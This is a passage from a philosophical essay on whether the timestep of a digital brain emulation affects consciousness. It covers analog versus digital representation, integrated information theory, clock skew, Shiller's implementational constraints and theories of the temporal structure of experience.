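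On a milder version, experience becomes fuller as the timesteps get shorter. The timestep would then matter directly, but its defenders would have to explain how much experience each step size provides and why. The switching case from the previous section is also a problem for this version, because the person would not notice their experience becoming fuller or thinner.

The strict version is also hard to state precisely, because it is unclear what must be continuous. The voltages in a digital chip take time to change between 0 and 5 volts. *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?* (Eliasmith, 2000) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a digital component as one that is nearly always in one of two extreme states and passes only briefly through the continuum between them. If any continuous physical change were enough, ordinary computers would already meet the requirement.

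Someone who thinks that continuity matters must therefore mean that certain quantities have to vary continuously, presumably those that correspond to membrane potentials and other parts of the brain's activity. This is close to Fekete and Edelman's demand that the organization fit the machine. It is also harder to defend, because one must explain why these quantities have to vary smoothly when it doesn't matter what they are made of.

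Quantities in the brain may not be perfectly smooth either. In a cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, changing the membrane potential by 1 mV takes a net movement of about 620,000 elementary charges across the membrane, and ions carry charge in whole units. The smooth curve in the neuron equation is an average over these movements. As far as anyone knows, ions move continuously through space and time, so this doesn't prove that brains are discrete. But if physicists discovered that time came in steps, anyone who held that experience requires strictly continuous change would have to accept either that nobody had ever been conscious or that some steps are short enough for experience.

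### Analog representation without continuity

Corey Maley, a philosopher of computation, distinguishes analog from digital devices by how they represent quantities. On Maley's account, an analog device represents a magnitude by another magnitude that grows and shrinks with it, while a digital device represents a number by a string of digits. This differs from how people often use the words, with "analog" meaning continuous and "digital" meaning discrete.

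Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, use fuel gauges to explain how analog devices differ from digital ones. An old dial turns smoothly as the tank empties, while a newer display shows a bar whose segments disappear one at a time. Both are analog, even though the bar changes in steps, because less fuel means a smaller angle or a shorter bar. A display that reads "6.5" gallons is digital, because its digits change without becoming physically smaller.

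A computer's memory is digital in this sense. If a program stores a potential as a five-digit binary number, a rise from 15 to 16 units changes 01111 to 10000. The number of memory elements holding a 1 falls from four to one, even though the potential has risen.

Arvan and Maley use the distinction in an argument about experience:

1. In people, stimuli, neural signals and experience rise and fall together. A louder sound makes certain neurons fire faster, and the person hears it as louder.
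2. Assume micropsychism, the view that consciousness or its precursors belong to the basic physical properties of matter, such as mass and charge, and that human consciousness is built out of them.
3. To produce a coherent experience, a brain must then combine these basic magnitudes in a way that follows what they represent.
4. A digital computer's physical magnitudes don't follow what they represent. They only encode digits.
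5. A digital mind's experience would therefore be a scramble, like static on an old television, unless it happened to be coherent by chance.

To illustrate the last step, they suppose that five volts carries a little redness and zero volts a little greenness. A string of digits that stands for a shade of blue would then produce only a jumble of red and green. The colors would be spread over space if the computer held all the digits at once, and would flicker if it processed them one after another.

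More voltage levels wouldn't solve the problem. A decimal machine could store 828 as eight volts, two volts and eight volts, but the same voltage would stand for 800 in the first position and 8 in the last. The choice of voltages is also arbitrary, and a computer may store some digits as voltages and others as magnetic fields.

On Arvan and Maley's argument, a shorter timestep wouldn't help a digital emulation, because it changes how often the computer rewrites a number, not how it represents the number. A machine that represented each membrane potential by an amount of charge and adjusted the charge every 0.1 ms would be analog in Maley's sense, even though it advanced in steps. Fekete and Edelman would reject this machine as a candidate for experience because it isn't continuous in time, but Arvan and Maley's argument gives no reason to reject it for its steps.

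They present their conclusion as conditional. They grant that the digital mind would behave just as people do, and that functionalism gives no clear reason to doubt it could have coherent experience. *Non-analogical panpsychism*, a reply to their paper, argues that AI might be conscious even if panpsychism is true.

The first step may also prove less than the argument needs. A firing rate is a count of spikes over time, not a basic physical magnitude like charge, and some digital hardware has similar physical counts. When a simulated neuron fires faster on a neuromorphic chip, the chip sends more spike messages per simulated second. Arvan and Maley anticipate such hardware and reply that it might still fail to combine the basic magnitudes in the right way. But they also say that nobody knows how brains combine them. Without that knowledge, it is hard to be confident that digital machines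 couldn't do the same.

### Leaving something out of the model

Critics of digital emulation often point to brain processes that simple models ignore, such as electric fields. A neuron's currents change the voltage in the fluid around it, which slightly affects neighboring neurons even without a synapse between them. Milinkovic and Aru count such interactions among the basic operations of biological computation, and Arvan and Maley cite them as evidence that brains are partly analog.

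Most large simulations include only synapses, so they leave out electric fields. If those fields matter, the simulations are incomplete, and a shorter timestep can't fix that, just as it couldn't restore the fly's missing electrical connection.

But an omission is not a consequence of working in steps, because the builder can add the missing process to the equations. A standard approximation treats each small piece of membrane as a point source of current:

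φ_i = (1/4πσ) · Σ I_k / r_ik

Here φ_i is the voltage in the fluid next to piece i of membrane, I_k is the current flowing out through piece k, r_ik is the distance between the two pieces, and σ is the tissue's conductivity. The sum runs over the other pieces of membrane. A change in φ_i changes the membrane potential, so it directly affects how the neuron behaves. Each neuron needs at least two pieces, because the currents entering and leaving a whole cell cancel out.

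The program can calculate these voltages at every step, but this takes a lot of computation. With two pieces per neuron, the fruit fly model would have about 345,000 pieces, and the program would have to consider about 119 billion pairs unless it grouped distant pieces together. Milinkovic himself works on whole-brain models that include field dynamics.

Once the model includes the fields, the timestep matters for them as it does for the rest of the simulation. The fields spread almost instantly, so the program can't rely on a transmission delay to keep the calculation accurate, and it must handle them as carefully as electrical connections between cells.

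The same goes for chemical gradients, ion channels and neurons that never spike. Each adds variables and perhaps a faster process, so a more complete model may need a shorter step. Someone might still argue that experience requires a real electric field and not a calculated one. That objection concerns the computer's physical makeup, and it would apply equally to a simulated field with no timestep.

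### How much information continuity can carry

Eliasmith argues that, for explaining thought, the brain is not continuous. He says a system can be discrete at one timescale and continuous at another. To find the relevant timescale for the brain, he asks how much information a neuron can send through the timing of its spikes.

Suppose that a neuron fires 10 times a second on average, and a receiver divides time into bins and notes which ones contain a spike. Narrower bins allow more distinct messages. For bins that are much shorter than the average interval between spikes, the most information one spike can carry is about log₂(e/(r·Δt)) bits, where r is the firing rate, Δt is the width of a bin and e is about 2.718:

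| Width of a time bin | Most information per spike, without noise |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 8.1 bits |
| 0.1 ms | 11.4 bits |
| 0.01 ms | 14.7 bits |
| 0.001 ms | 18.1 bits |

Halving the time bin adds one bit to the recorded time of a spike, and the halving can continue without limit. If a spike's exact timing mattered, each spike would carry an infinite amount of information, which no digital computer could record.

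Noise limits the precision of spike timing in the brain. Noise in a nerve fibre shifts a spike's arrival by a few microseconds over 10 cm, and unreliable synapses add far more uncertainty. Eliasmith cites work by Fred Rieke and colleagues, who found that neural coding was most efficient when they measured spike times to about 0.4 ms, and less efficient with finer bins. Real neurons seem to transmit about 3 to 7 bits per spike. Eliasmith concludes that the brain is discrete in time, with a step of around 1 ms.

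He compares the brain to a slide rule, a calculating device with a continuous scale. The scale can take infinitely many positions, but a person can tell only a limited number of them apart. Similarly, a neuron can use only as much of another neuron's signal as it can distinguish from noise.

This is a strong argument against the idea that thought depends on infinitely fine differences. But it doesn't show that 1 ms is a safe timestep, given the earlier problems with locating sounds and false synchrony. A program may need to calculate spike times more precisely than a neuron can detect them.

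Eliasmith also assumes that all information passes through spikes before it affects thought. Milinkovic and Aru would reject this, since they think graded potentials and electric fields compute too. Eliasmith answers this kind of objection by arguing that noise limits any other signal as well. A graded potential may carry more information than a train of spikes, but still only a finite amount.

The argument can't rule out that experience depends on the continuous process itself rather than on any information it carries. A neuron's membrane potential varies smoothly even if other neurons can't detect the finest variations.

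### Why an undetectable difference should matter

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask people who think biology matters for consciousness to explain why the differences they point to should matter. The paper distinguishes two positions. On the first, a machine could process information just as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. On the second, biology matters because it allows some kind of information processing that machines can't achieve.

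Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support the view that a machine could do everything a brain does and still lack consciousness. Researchers ultimately study consciousness through reports and other behavior, which would be the same whether or not the machine was conscious. The same argument applies to the claim that a stepwise emulation functions perfectly but feels nothing. They accept that such a claim could be true, but think it can play no role in science.

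The claim that biology processes information in a unique way is testable, but showing that brains differ from computers isn't enough to support it. Klatzmann and Doerig's main example of such a difference is continuity. A digital simulation of a chaotic system soon leaves the exact path of the original, but both stay within the same overall pattern of behavior, called an attractor. Weather is chaotic, yet computer models capture the size, speed and formation of hurricanes. If they can do this without exact continuity, anyone who thinks consciousness requires it has to explain why.

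The comparison with weather supports the view that a stepwise emulation could function like a brain. It gives less support to the view that the emulation would feel anything, because a simulated hurricane has the same shape as a real one but doesn't make anything wet. Klatzmann and Doerig set that dispute aside.

They also suggest that a defender of chaos could make a real prediction, such as that people are conscious when their brain activity is in one region of its attractor and unconscious when it is in another. Researchers could test this by comparing recordings from people who are awake, dreaming or in dreamless sleep. But if the prediction held, it would support a link between consciousness and the pattern of brain activity, which a digital emulation might reproduce. To show that continuity itself mattered, researchers would need two systems that differed only in continuity. They would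 also need a sign of experience that didn't depend on behavior, and none is known.

Functionalists face this difficulty too, since no experiment can show that the stepwise emulation feels something. Asking for a reason to think continuity matters therefore does not prove that it is irrelevant. But continuity is still a poor guide for someone building an emulation, because brains and computers differ in countless other undetectable ways, and someone could claim that any of them was essential.

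Brain implants provide a little evidence about artificial parts. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual cortex through implanted electrodes. If the patient's reports are reliable, an artificial source of signals can contribute to an experience. But the electrodes only triggered activity in living neurons, which still changed continuously, so we can't tell from this case whether a brain made entirely of parts that change in steps would see anything.

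## Whether it matters when and how the hardware carries out each step

An emulation of a person could run with 0.1 ms steps on a computer that needs an hour for each one. A simulated second would then take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. A spike with a transmission delay of 2 ms would arrive 20 hours after the neuron fired, and the person would need seven months to say a half-second "hello". Yet the program would compute the same numbers in the same order as on a machine that ran in real time.

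A step could take an hour because the chips have an extremely slow clock. The chips might instead tick a billion times a second and stay busy for the whole hour because the model is so detailed, or they might finish the step in one second and sit idle for the rest of the hour. If experience depends only on the causal organization of the simulated network, these differences don't matter. Campero and colleagues point out that standard models of digital computation include the number of steps but not how long each one takes. They also quote a question about whether a computer's experiences would be periodic if its clock ticked once in a thousand years.

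### Computations with deadlines

Ritchie and Klein argue in *Computing in the nick of time* that many computers have to act at the right time to do their job, whereas the usual view requires only that they turn the right inputs into the right outputs. Their example is the Atari 2600 version of the video game Pac-Man. The television drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds. The console had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to change the graphics settings while the electron beam was crossing the screen, just before it reached the second half of the line. A change that came too early or too late would spoil the picture. Because of these limits, the round dots of the arcade game became rectangles.

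Engineers call this real-time computing and distinguish three kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline means total failure. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, though the system can tolerate an occasional miss. A result that misses a soft deadline loses value as time passes. Ritchie and Klein argue that an explanation of how a machine reliably delivers answers on time has to include the hardware. They maintain this even if time is treated as part of the answer, so that the task is to compute a pair (A, T), where T is when answer A is due, because knowing when an answer is due doesn't explain how the machine reliably delivers it then.

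They suggest that the brain is also a real-time computer. Catching a ball, for example, has a hard deadline. A ball thrown across a room lands after half a second. If the slow emulation controlled a robot trying to catch it, the computer would have completed about one seven-thousandth of a step by then.

But if the room, the ball and the body are simulated too, they slow down along with the brain. The ball still takes 5,000 steps to arrive, so the hand has as many steps to meet it. Ritchie and Klein define deadlines by the other systems a computer has to work with, so a sealed simulation has no deadlines in hardware time. The brain's internal timing doesn't change either. The 20 ms over which a learning synapse compares spikes lasts 200 steps, whether the hardware takes 20 ms or more than a week to run them. Contact with the outside world would require a buffer. If a visitor asked a three-second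 question, the builder would have to record it and play it to the emulated person over nearly three and a half years.

Ritchie and Klein write about how to explain what computers do, and they don't claim that experience depends on timing. Campero and colleagues think their point is a reason to adopt a richer version of functionalism rather than give it up. If timing relations are part of a functional organization, a slow emulation in a simulated world keeps them, while one connected directly to the real world loses them, and the loss would be obvious from its behavior.

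### Integrated information theory and its choice of grain

According to integrated information theory, experience depends on what a system's physical parts can do to each other, not on the function they perform together. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed the theory, defends it with Christof Koch in *Consciousness* (2014), which describes experience as an intrinsic property of mechanisms that have the power to shape their own possible past and future states. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this power a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately.

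The two units described earlier copy each other's value in a synchronous update, so from (+1, −1) they can only go to (−1, +1). Replacing the signals between them with random ones makes all four next states equally likely. The pair's effect on its next state therefore depends on the connection between the units, so the pair is integrated. If each unit instead keeps its own value, cutting the pair in two changes nothing, and Φ is zero.

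In a larger system, Φ depends on the cut that makes the least difference. A complete analysis repeats the calculation for every group of units and every grain, meaning the unit size and length of time treated as basic. The length of time matters even for the copying pair, which is integrated over one update but not over two. After two updates, each unit is back at its original value, as if it had never changed. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, experience exists only at the grain where Φ is highest.

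Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer running a detailed brain simulation would divide into many tiny systems with low Φ, because each digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others. These systems would exist on the timescale of the computer's clock. If the slow emulation's computer had processors as fast as the Digital Brain's, it would go through about four trillion clock ticks in a single step.

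According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defense of the theory, this holds whatever software the computer runs. The timestep is part of the software, so changing h from 0.1 to 0.001 ms changes the numbers in memory and how often the program revises them, but not the wiring. If the theory is right, the change can't give the emulated person experience or take it away, and the hour doesn't matter either, because the person would feel nothing on this computer at any speed.

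Chalmers has asked why the computer doesn't have a high Φ at some coarser grain, since integrated information theory considers every level of description. Someone could group millions of transistors into a unit that stands for one neuron, and treat the four trillion ticks of an hour as one update. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ stays low at every level, because the simulated neurons affect each other only through shared components such as the processor.

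Nobody can calculate Φ for a real computer because the number of possible cuts grows too quickly with the number of units. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) instead applied the theory to systems built from simple on-off units. One of these, a basic stored-program computer, simulated another with full functional equivalence. The two still did not have the same experience by the theory's measures, whatever the simulated system was doing.

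### When the timestep is built into the chip

*What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense that people are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. A chip can be called neuromorphic without having such a structure. On SpiNNaker machines, for example, each core is a small conventional processor that updates many simulated neurons in turn. A chip with a separate physical circuit for every neuron is a better candidate.

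On such a chip, the length of the timestep could matter even according to integrated information theory. Suppose all the circuits change state together at a clock signal, once per step. With 0.001 ms steps, a neuron with a 10 ms time constant moves only 0.01% of the way back to rest in one update. Its next state depends almost entirely on its own present state, as with the units that keep their own values, so the chip would be poorly integrated over a single update. Φ would probably be highest over a longer interval. If that interval were 10 ms of model time, the causal structure might be much the same whether it contained 100 steps of 0.1 ms or 10,000 steps of 0.001 ms. With steps of 10 ms or more, the causal structure would change.

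The clock could also tick once an hour. Every circuit would hold its value between ticks, so Φ could only be high over hours or days. There is no upper limit on the grain under the theory, and this very slow silicon brain could apparently be conscious, even though a much faster ordinary computer running the same network would not be.

### Doing the same thing with different wiring

The main objection to the theory is that it assigns different experiences to systems that function identically. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three networks, each made of three on-off units. Each network counts the 1s it receives and turns on its output after eight of them, and all three pass through their eight states in the same cycle. But they are wired differently, so one has a rich causal structure and a high Φ, another has a simpler structure and a lower Φ, and the third splits into two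 smaller systems and has a Φ of zero as a whole.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticizes the theory with a case of gradual neuron replacement like the one in Chalmers's argument. A similar problem arises for someone moved back and forth between a silicon brain of the right kind and an ordinary computer. If the theory is right, their experience would come and go without their noticing, much as in the dancing qualia thought experiment.

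Defenders of the theory reply that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer running it. The comparison explains why they accept the result, but it isn't evidence that the result is true. Astronomers can measure a real star's gravity, but no one can tell from the behavior of the three counting networks which has the most experience.

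Kanai and Ma agree with the theory that the relevant structure has to belong to the system itself. But they think that choosing the hardware elements as units already imposes an engineer's view of the computer. A unit could instead be a combination of many elements. They also question the exclusion postulate, without claiming that it is false. If a system can have experience at more than one grain, the slow emulation could have experience at the grain of its hour-long steps, whatever is true of its transistors. But giving up exclusion would not be enough if Φ is also low at the coarse grain, so the choice of units is the more important dispute.

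Kanai and Ma distinguish between types of hardware. A builder could give every timestep its own copy of the circuits instead of updating the same memory cells each time. One copy would compute the network's state at 0.1 ms and pass it to the next, which would compute the state at 0.2 ms, and so on, with 10,000 copies for each simulated second. This "unfolded" machine produces the same outputs, but signals only move forward through it, so its Φ is zero.

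Kanai and Ma compare the two designs using a network of two units. In the ordinary version, an experimenter can change everything that follows by holding one unit at a fixed value. In the unfolded version, a different component plays that unit's part at each step, so the experimenter has to fix every one of those components. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two machines have different internal organizations, but leave open whether the difference matters for experience. So even a functionalist may care whether the same hardware persists from one step to the next.

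### Clock skew and software time

A computer carries out each update over a short interval. In *Digital and analog states, consciousness and clock skew*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) describes chips in which a voltage below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and one above 2 volts counts as 1. A voltage changing from one to the other passes through values that count as neither. A clock signal determines when each component's value counts, but it reaches some components slightly later than others, which engineers call clock skew. By the time the signal reaches component B, component A may already have begun its next change, so there may be no physical moment at which every component has a valid digital value.

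The state of the simulated network at 5.1 ms depends on many components. If Pruss is right, this state may exist only in "software time", an abstraction that combines slightly different physical times. Pruss argues that if a computer's experience followed software time, it would make no sense to ask whether the computer is conscious right now.

Pruss admits not knowing whether this happens in practice. Within one processor, designers keep the skew much shorter than a clock tick, so there is usually a moment when all the stored values have settled. But an emulation can spread a single update over a much longer time. In the slow emulation, a single processor could finish the last neuron almost an hour after the first. The complete new state would then stay in memory until the program began to replace it. If some processors ran ahead of others, as some programs allow, the complete state for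 one moment of model time might never be in memory all at once.

Pruss considers three conclusions:

1. Experience has to follow physical time in a well-defined way, so computers can't be conscious.
2. Something similar probably happens in brains, so either human experience isn't based on the brain or it doesn't follow physical time. If it doesn't follow physical time, Pruss adds, the way people experience time is a poor reason to think that the present is objectively special.
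3. Any physical system will pass through meaningless states on the way from one meaningful state to the next. If the mind depends on the brain, the brain must therefore have something like a clock signal, or experience could not have its well-defined unity.

The prediction that brains have a clock signal doesn't fit what is known about them, because brain rhythms don't give all neurons a common tick. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons also fired once a second, and each spike lasted a millisecond, about 86 million neurons would be in the middle of a spike at any moment. Experience therefore can't require a moment when every neuron is clearly firing or clearly silent, because brains have no such moments.

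The case against conscious computers runs into the same difficulty if it relies on the lack of a common moment. Brains and chips both always have a definite physical state. Every membrane has some potential, even in the middle of a spike, and a voltage of 1.4 volts is definite even if it is undefined as a digit. To distinguish the two, a defender of the case would have to argue that experience depends on the physical quantities and not on the digits they stand for. That argument is close to the demand for continuity or analog representation, and clock skew adds little to it.

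In a discussion below the post, Pruss suggests that an in-between voltage might count as the digit it is about to become. Without a time limit, this rule could apply too widely. In a deterministic universe, today's solar system may be bound to produce a particular computer in a hundred years, but it would be odd to say that the computer's digital states already exist. Limiting the rule to changes within the current clock tick would avoid this problem.

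That leaves the possibility that experience is based on the brain but doesn't follow physical time moment by moment. This seems the most plausible conclusion to draw from brains, and it makes hour-long steps less worrying. In another post, Pruss imagines the opposite extreme, a computer made of perfectly rigid gears. One turn of a crank moves all the gears and computes every state of a person's life simultaneously. Pruss argues that if computation is enough for experience, years of experience would need no succession in real time, unless the causal order of the gears counts as a kind of time.

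A functionalist can deny that the gear computer has experiences and still accept that the slow emulation does. Like the unfolded machine, the gear computer has different parts for each result, and no part changes because of its own earlier state. In the slow emulation, each state causes the next, however long that takes.

### Who or what does the updating

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, starts from functionalism and asks what it takes for a machine to have the right organization for consciousness. The most permissive answer requires only that there be some way of dividing the machine into parts whose states change in the right pattern. Shiller thinks this is too permissive. In one example, a publisher produces a yearly atlas that records the state of every neuron in one brain. The editors work out each edition from the previous one and the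 brain's latest inputs, so over the decades the printed pages follow the dynamics of a living brain. Shiller finds it implausible that the atlases are conscious.

Even if the editors produced 10,000 editions a second instead of one a year, the books would hardly seem more conscious, because the editors would still make every change and the ink would do nothing. This suggests that the slow pace isn't what makes the books seem unconscious. If every process in a living brain slowed down by a factor of 36 million, as in the slow emulation that takes an hour per update, each neuron would still act directly on the next, and it is much less clear that experience would disappear.

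Shiller proposes several constraints that would exclude cases like the atlas, and three of them bear directly on how a computer updates neurons. Causal integration requires the material that makes up a part to be active in producing that part's changes. A neuron can directly stimulate its neighbors, whereas a potential stored in memory stays there until a processor reads and replaces it. Continuity requires a part to consist of the same material over time, but a program may store the same neuron's potential in different places at different times. The constraint against detachment requires it to be settled which material fills a role while the material is filling it, but some systems choose a processor for the next stage of a calculation only when they reach it.

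A builder could answer the point about causal integration by counting the processor as part of whichever neuron it is updating. On a serial machine, all the neurons would then share one processor. That conflicts with another constraint Shiller discusses, that different parts must not share material. But Shiller warns that this constraint may be too strict, because the functional parts of a human brain might overlap too.

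To support causal integration and continuity, Shiller imagines a "brain transducer", a machine that dismantles a frozen brain and builds a new frozen brain in the state the old one would have reached a moment later. It then does the same to the new brain. Shiller's intuition is that this series of frozen brains would not be conscious. The slow emulation similarly produces one new frozen state every hour. Shiller acknowledges that intuitions about such strange machines are weak evidence and claims only that constraints of this kind are plausible.

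These constraints don't limit how long an update takes or how much model time it covers. With a shorter timestep, the transducer would produce more frozen brains per simulated second, each as inactive as before. Shiller's suggested remedies concern the hardware. A builder could reserve a fixed region of memory for each part of the network, or use a chip like Loihi, which stores connection strengths where it uses them.

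An emulated person could also get only one step an hour because the computer is running other emulations. This would happen if each step took one second and the machine served 3,600 emulations in rotation. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, describes a similar arrangement, in which clusters of graphics processors interweave the calculations for many chatbot conversations. Supposing that each calculation would produce consciousness if it ran alone, Shiller finds it coherent to hold either that the cluster can contain many interwoven minds or that it can contain at most one.

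Shiller sees no clear way to choose between them. Counting 3,600 people seems more natural for the emulations, because neurons in different emulations never exchange spikes and each network would respond in its own way to a change in its input. But if the cluster can contain at most one mind, the order in which a computer schedules its work could determine whether an emulated person exists as a separate subject, even though the timestep and everything the person does stay the same.

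## Timesteps and the moments of experience

With 0.1 ms steps, an emulated brain passes through 10,000 computed states in every simulated second. If the emulated person has experiences at all, whether they also come in 10,000 pieces a second depends on how the timing of an experience relates to the timing of the process behind it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about that even for ordinary brains.

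According to *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition*, theories that human perception comes in frames typically use frames of about 100 to 200 ms and connect them to brain rhythms. A 100 ms frame would span 1,000 steps of 0.1 ms. If an emulated person had such frames, something in the network's activity would have to end each frame and begin the next. The timestep couldn't do this, because the program treats every step alike. If the builder halved the timestep, each frame would still last 100 ms but would contain 2,000 steps.

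The jumps also differ in size. A neuron's potential usually changes very little in 0.1 ms, so consecutive computed states are almost the same. A new perceptual frame would update what the person sees all at once.

### Whether human perception comes in frames

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen describes an experiment that Michael Herzog and colleagues published in 2020. They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some with a small sideways offset. Two opposite offsets cancelled out in what people saw if they came within 450 ms of each other. With three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together.

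This is hard to explain if the brain continuously combines whatever arrived in the last 450 ms. At 490 ms, that sliding window would reach back to 40 ms. It would exclude the first offset but include the second and third, which should then cancel. The result makes more sense if the brain collects information in separate batches and the third offset came too late for the first batch.

In *Building perception block by block*, Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) explain findings of this kind with a two-stage theory. They propose that the brain first processes information unconsciously and continuously for several hundred milliseconds, and that the finished result then becomes conscious at a single moment. In an earlier version of the theory, conscious perception updates whenever the network settles on an interpretation, so the updates aren't regularly spaced as timesteps are.

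The experiment shows how the brain groups information, but not necessarily when experiences occur. Mogensen accepts it as evidence that the content of experience changes in jumps, but not that people are briefly unconscious between percepts. Consciousness might work like a liquid crystal display, which holds each image until the next one replaces it.

Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues argued in *In the interest of saving time* (2018) that neurons respond too slowly for perception to be discrete. They used recordings from the visual cortex of an awake monkey, made with a dye that reveals changes in voltage, while the monkey viewed striped patterns for 50 ms at a time. From these, they estimated how this part of the brain reacts to a very brief stimulus, and then predicted how it would react to a signal that switches abruptly between levels. At 2 Hz, the predicted activity followed the signal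 in clear steps. At 20 Hz, which they consider a plausible rate for perceiving rapid movement, the steps disappeared and the predicted activity changed smoothly.

The 20 Hz result is a prediction from a linear model, and it could be wrong if the cortex responds in a strongly nonlinear way. Fekete and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite recordings from cats that suggest real responses may be even slower than the model predicts.

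The weaker part of their argument is the assumption that seeing smooth movement requires many updates a second. Doerig and colleagues reply that a single brain state can represent a whole movement, through the output of neurons that detect motion, just as it can represent a color. One update every 450 ms, or a little over two a second, might then be enough. The model of the monkey's cortex produced clear steps at close to that rate.

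Fekete and colleagues had anticipated this answer. If one unchanging state represents a movement, they say, then either people don't really experience the movement or their experience changes while their brain does not. Doerig and colleagues accept something like the first option. They think an experience of motion only seems to extend in time. The dispute is therefore partly about what experience is, so more recordings may not settle it.

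*Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (White, 2018) reviewed the wider evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), White concluded that nobody has decisively refuted the idea of frames but that it has serious problems, including the lack of consistent evidence for any particular frame length. Doerig and colleagues also concede that no experiment has found a single sampling rate that holds across tasks.

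An emulation would probably not settle the question of frames either. If it functions like the original brain, the emulated person should report the same cancelling offsets with 0.1 ms steps as with 0.05 ms steps. This would show that the emulation groups information as people do, but the question would remain as open for the emulated person as it is for everyone else.

### Whether one computed state could be a snapshot

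The cinematic model seems to fit a stepwise computer naturally. Chuard (2025), in *Temporal Projectivism & Temporal Transparency*, defends a version on which people have successive snapshots of events and, strictly speaking, never perceive change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chuard accepts that people seem to perceive change, and he attributes this to the order of the snapshots, the gradual differences between them, memories of earlier ones, and people's inability to notice small gaps and jumps.

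Barry Dainton, a critic of the model, imagines five people standing in line near a tennis match with their eyes closed. Each opens their eyes for a moment, one after another. Together they have five snapshots of the game, but nobody sees the ball move. Dainton thinks that a single person whose experiences were equally separate wouldn't see it move either. Defenders can answer that a single person, unlike the five, would remember the earlier snapshots. Critics reply that remembering where the ball was is much less vivid than seeing it move.

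If snapshots are the right model, a builder might ask whether each computed state gives the emulated person one snapshot. A single state could contain the information that a ball is moving to the left, even though nearly all neurons are silent in it. A neuron that fires 10 times a second has only a one in 1,000 chance of firing in any particular 0.1 ms step. But the neurons' potentials and synaptic currents still carry traces of spikes from the last few milliseconds, and the neurons that detect motion may be partway through their response.

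This fits the "dynamic snapshot theory" in *Rethinking the Specious Present* (Prosser, 2017), according to which people can experience motion without an experience that spans an interval. For example, after someone stares at a waterfall, the bank beside it seems to move upward without getting any higher. This waterfall illusion suggests that people can experience motion even when nothing seems to change place.

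But containing the right information may not be enough for an experience. Nothing happens within a single computed state, so on a functionalist view an experience needs at least one transition from one state to the next, and probably many more. In the fruit fly model, a spike takes 18 steps to reach another neuron, and a signal takes at least 36 to go to a second neuron and back. If experience depends on neurons influencing each other in loops, even the briefest human experience would probably need dozens or hundreds of steps.

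On the philosopher Geoffrey Lee's account, many timesteps could belong to one very short experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee identifies experiences with neural processes, which always take some time, but holds that the briefest experiences, which he calls atomic, have no shorter experiences as parts. An emulation might compute 100 states during an atomic experience with 0.1 ms steps and 200 with 0.05 ms steps, but it would be one experience in both cases.

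A snapshot theorist who holds that there is one experience per state would have to say that halving the timestep gives the emulated person twice as many snapshots. Each new snapshot would be almost identical to its neighbors, and the person could not notice the difference. The stream of experience would therefore seem just as smooth, even on the view most favorable to the idea that computed states are experiences.

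### Whether steps can fill an interval

On the extensional model, hearing one note follow another is a single experience that takes time. Dainton holds that its earlier and later parts belong together because the person experiences them together. Someone listening to do, re and mi may have one experience of do followed by re, and another of re followed by mi. Both experiences include the same hearing of re, so the person hears re only once. Hours of unbroken consciousness are long chains of experiences that overlap in this way.

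Dainton estimates that one such experience lasts around half a second, or 5,000 steps of 0.1 ms. A stepwise process allows for overlap, since an experience based on steps 1 to 5,000 shares 4,000 steps with one based on steps 1,001 to 6,000. It is harder to say whether 5,000 computed states form something that lasts half a second or are merely 5,000 separate moments.

In later work, Dainton describes streams of consciousness as continua whose smallest parts always have some duration. A computed state describes the network at one moment of model time and has no duration in that sense, so it could not be one of these parts, but a run of several states could, because it covers a stretch of model time. Dainton is describing how experience seems from the inside, and in the book that sets out the overlap account he takes no position on how experience relates to physical processes. Someone who objects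 that a true continuum needs something to happen in the hardware at every moment of the stretch would therefore need a separate argument that experience can be continuous only if the process beneath it is.

In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) develops a version of the extensional model that better suits a stepwise brain. He argues that stretches of experience are more basic than the moments within them. Suppose a batsman watches a ball travel toward him for half a second. During a tiny part of that time, he has no separate experience of the short distance the ball covers. He experiences its flight at that moment only because the moment belongs to the longer experience.

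A ball traveling at 40 meters per second toward an emulated batsman moves 4 mm in each 0.1 ms step. If Phillips is right, we don't need to find an experience for each 4 mm movement. The missing moments between steps would matter only if they changed the half second as a whole, for example by changing how the network responds to the ball.

*Temporal Experiences and Their Parts* objects that extensionalists can't credibly distinguish one long experience from just a succession of its parts. This objection challenges the extensional model for both brains and emulations. If it succeeds, though, someone building an emulation has one less worry, because everyone's experience of change is then only a succession of short parts.

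### Gaps in a process and gaps in experience

Features of a process often don't show up in what the person experiences, so a gappy process doesn't by itself imply a gappy experience. The word "red" can be printed in black ink and still mean red. The philosopher Daniel Dennett likewise distinguishes the time that a brain process represents from the time at which the process happens. Doerig and colleagues suggest that the brain might register a 40 ms flash by a fixed signal that stands for "40 ms", with no need for an experience lasting 40 ms.

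On this view, an emulated person would hear a break in a note only if their brain represented a break. A real silence of 50 ms lasts 500 steps, so neurons in the hearing system have time to respond to it. They can't respond to the gap between two consecutive steps, because no simulated time passes in it.

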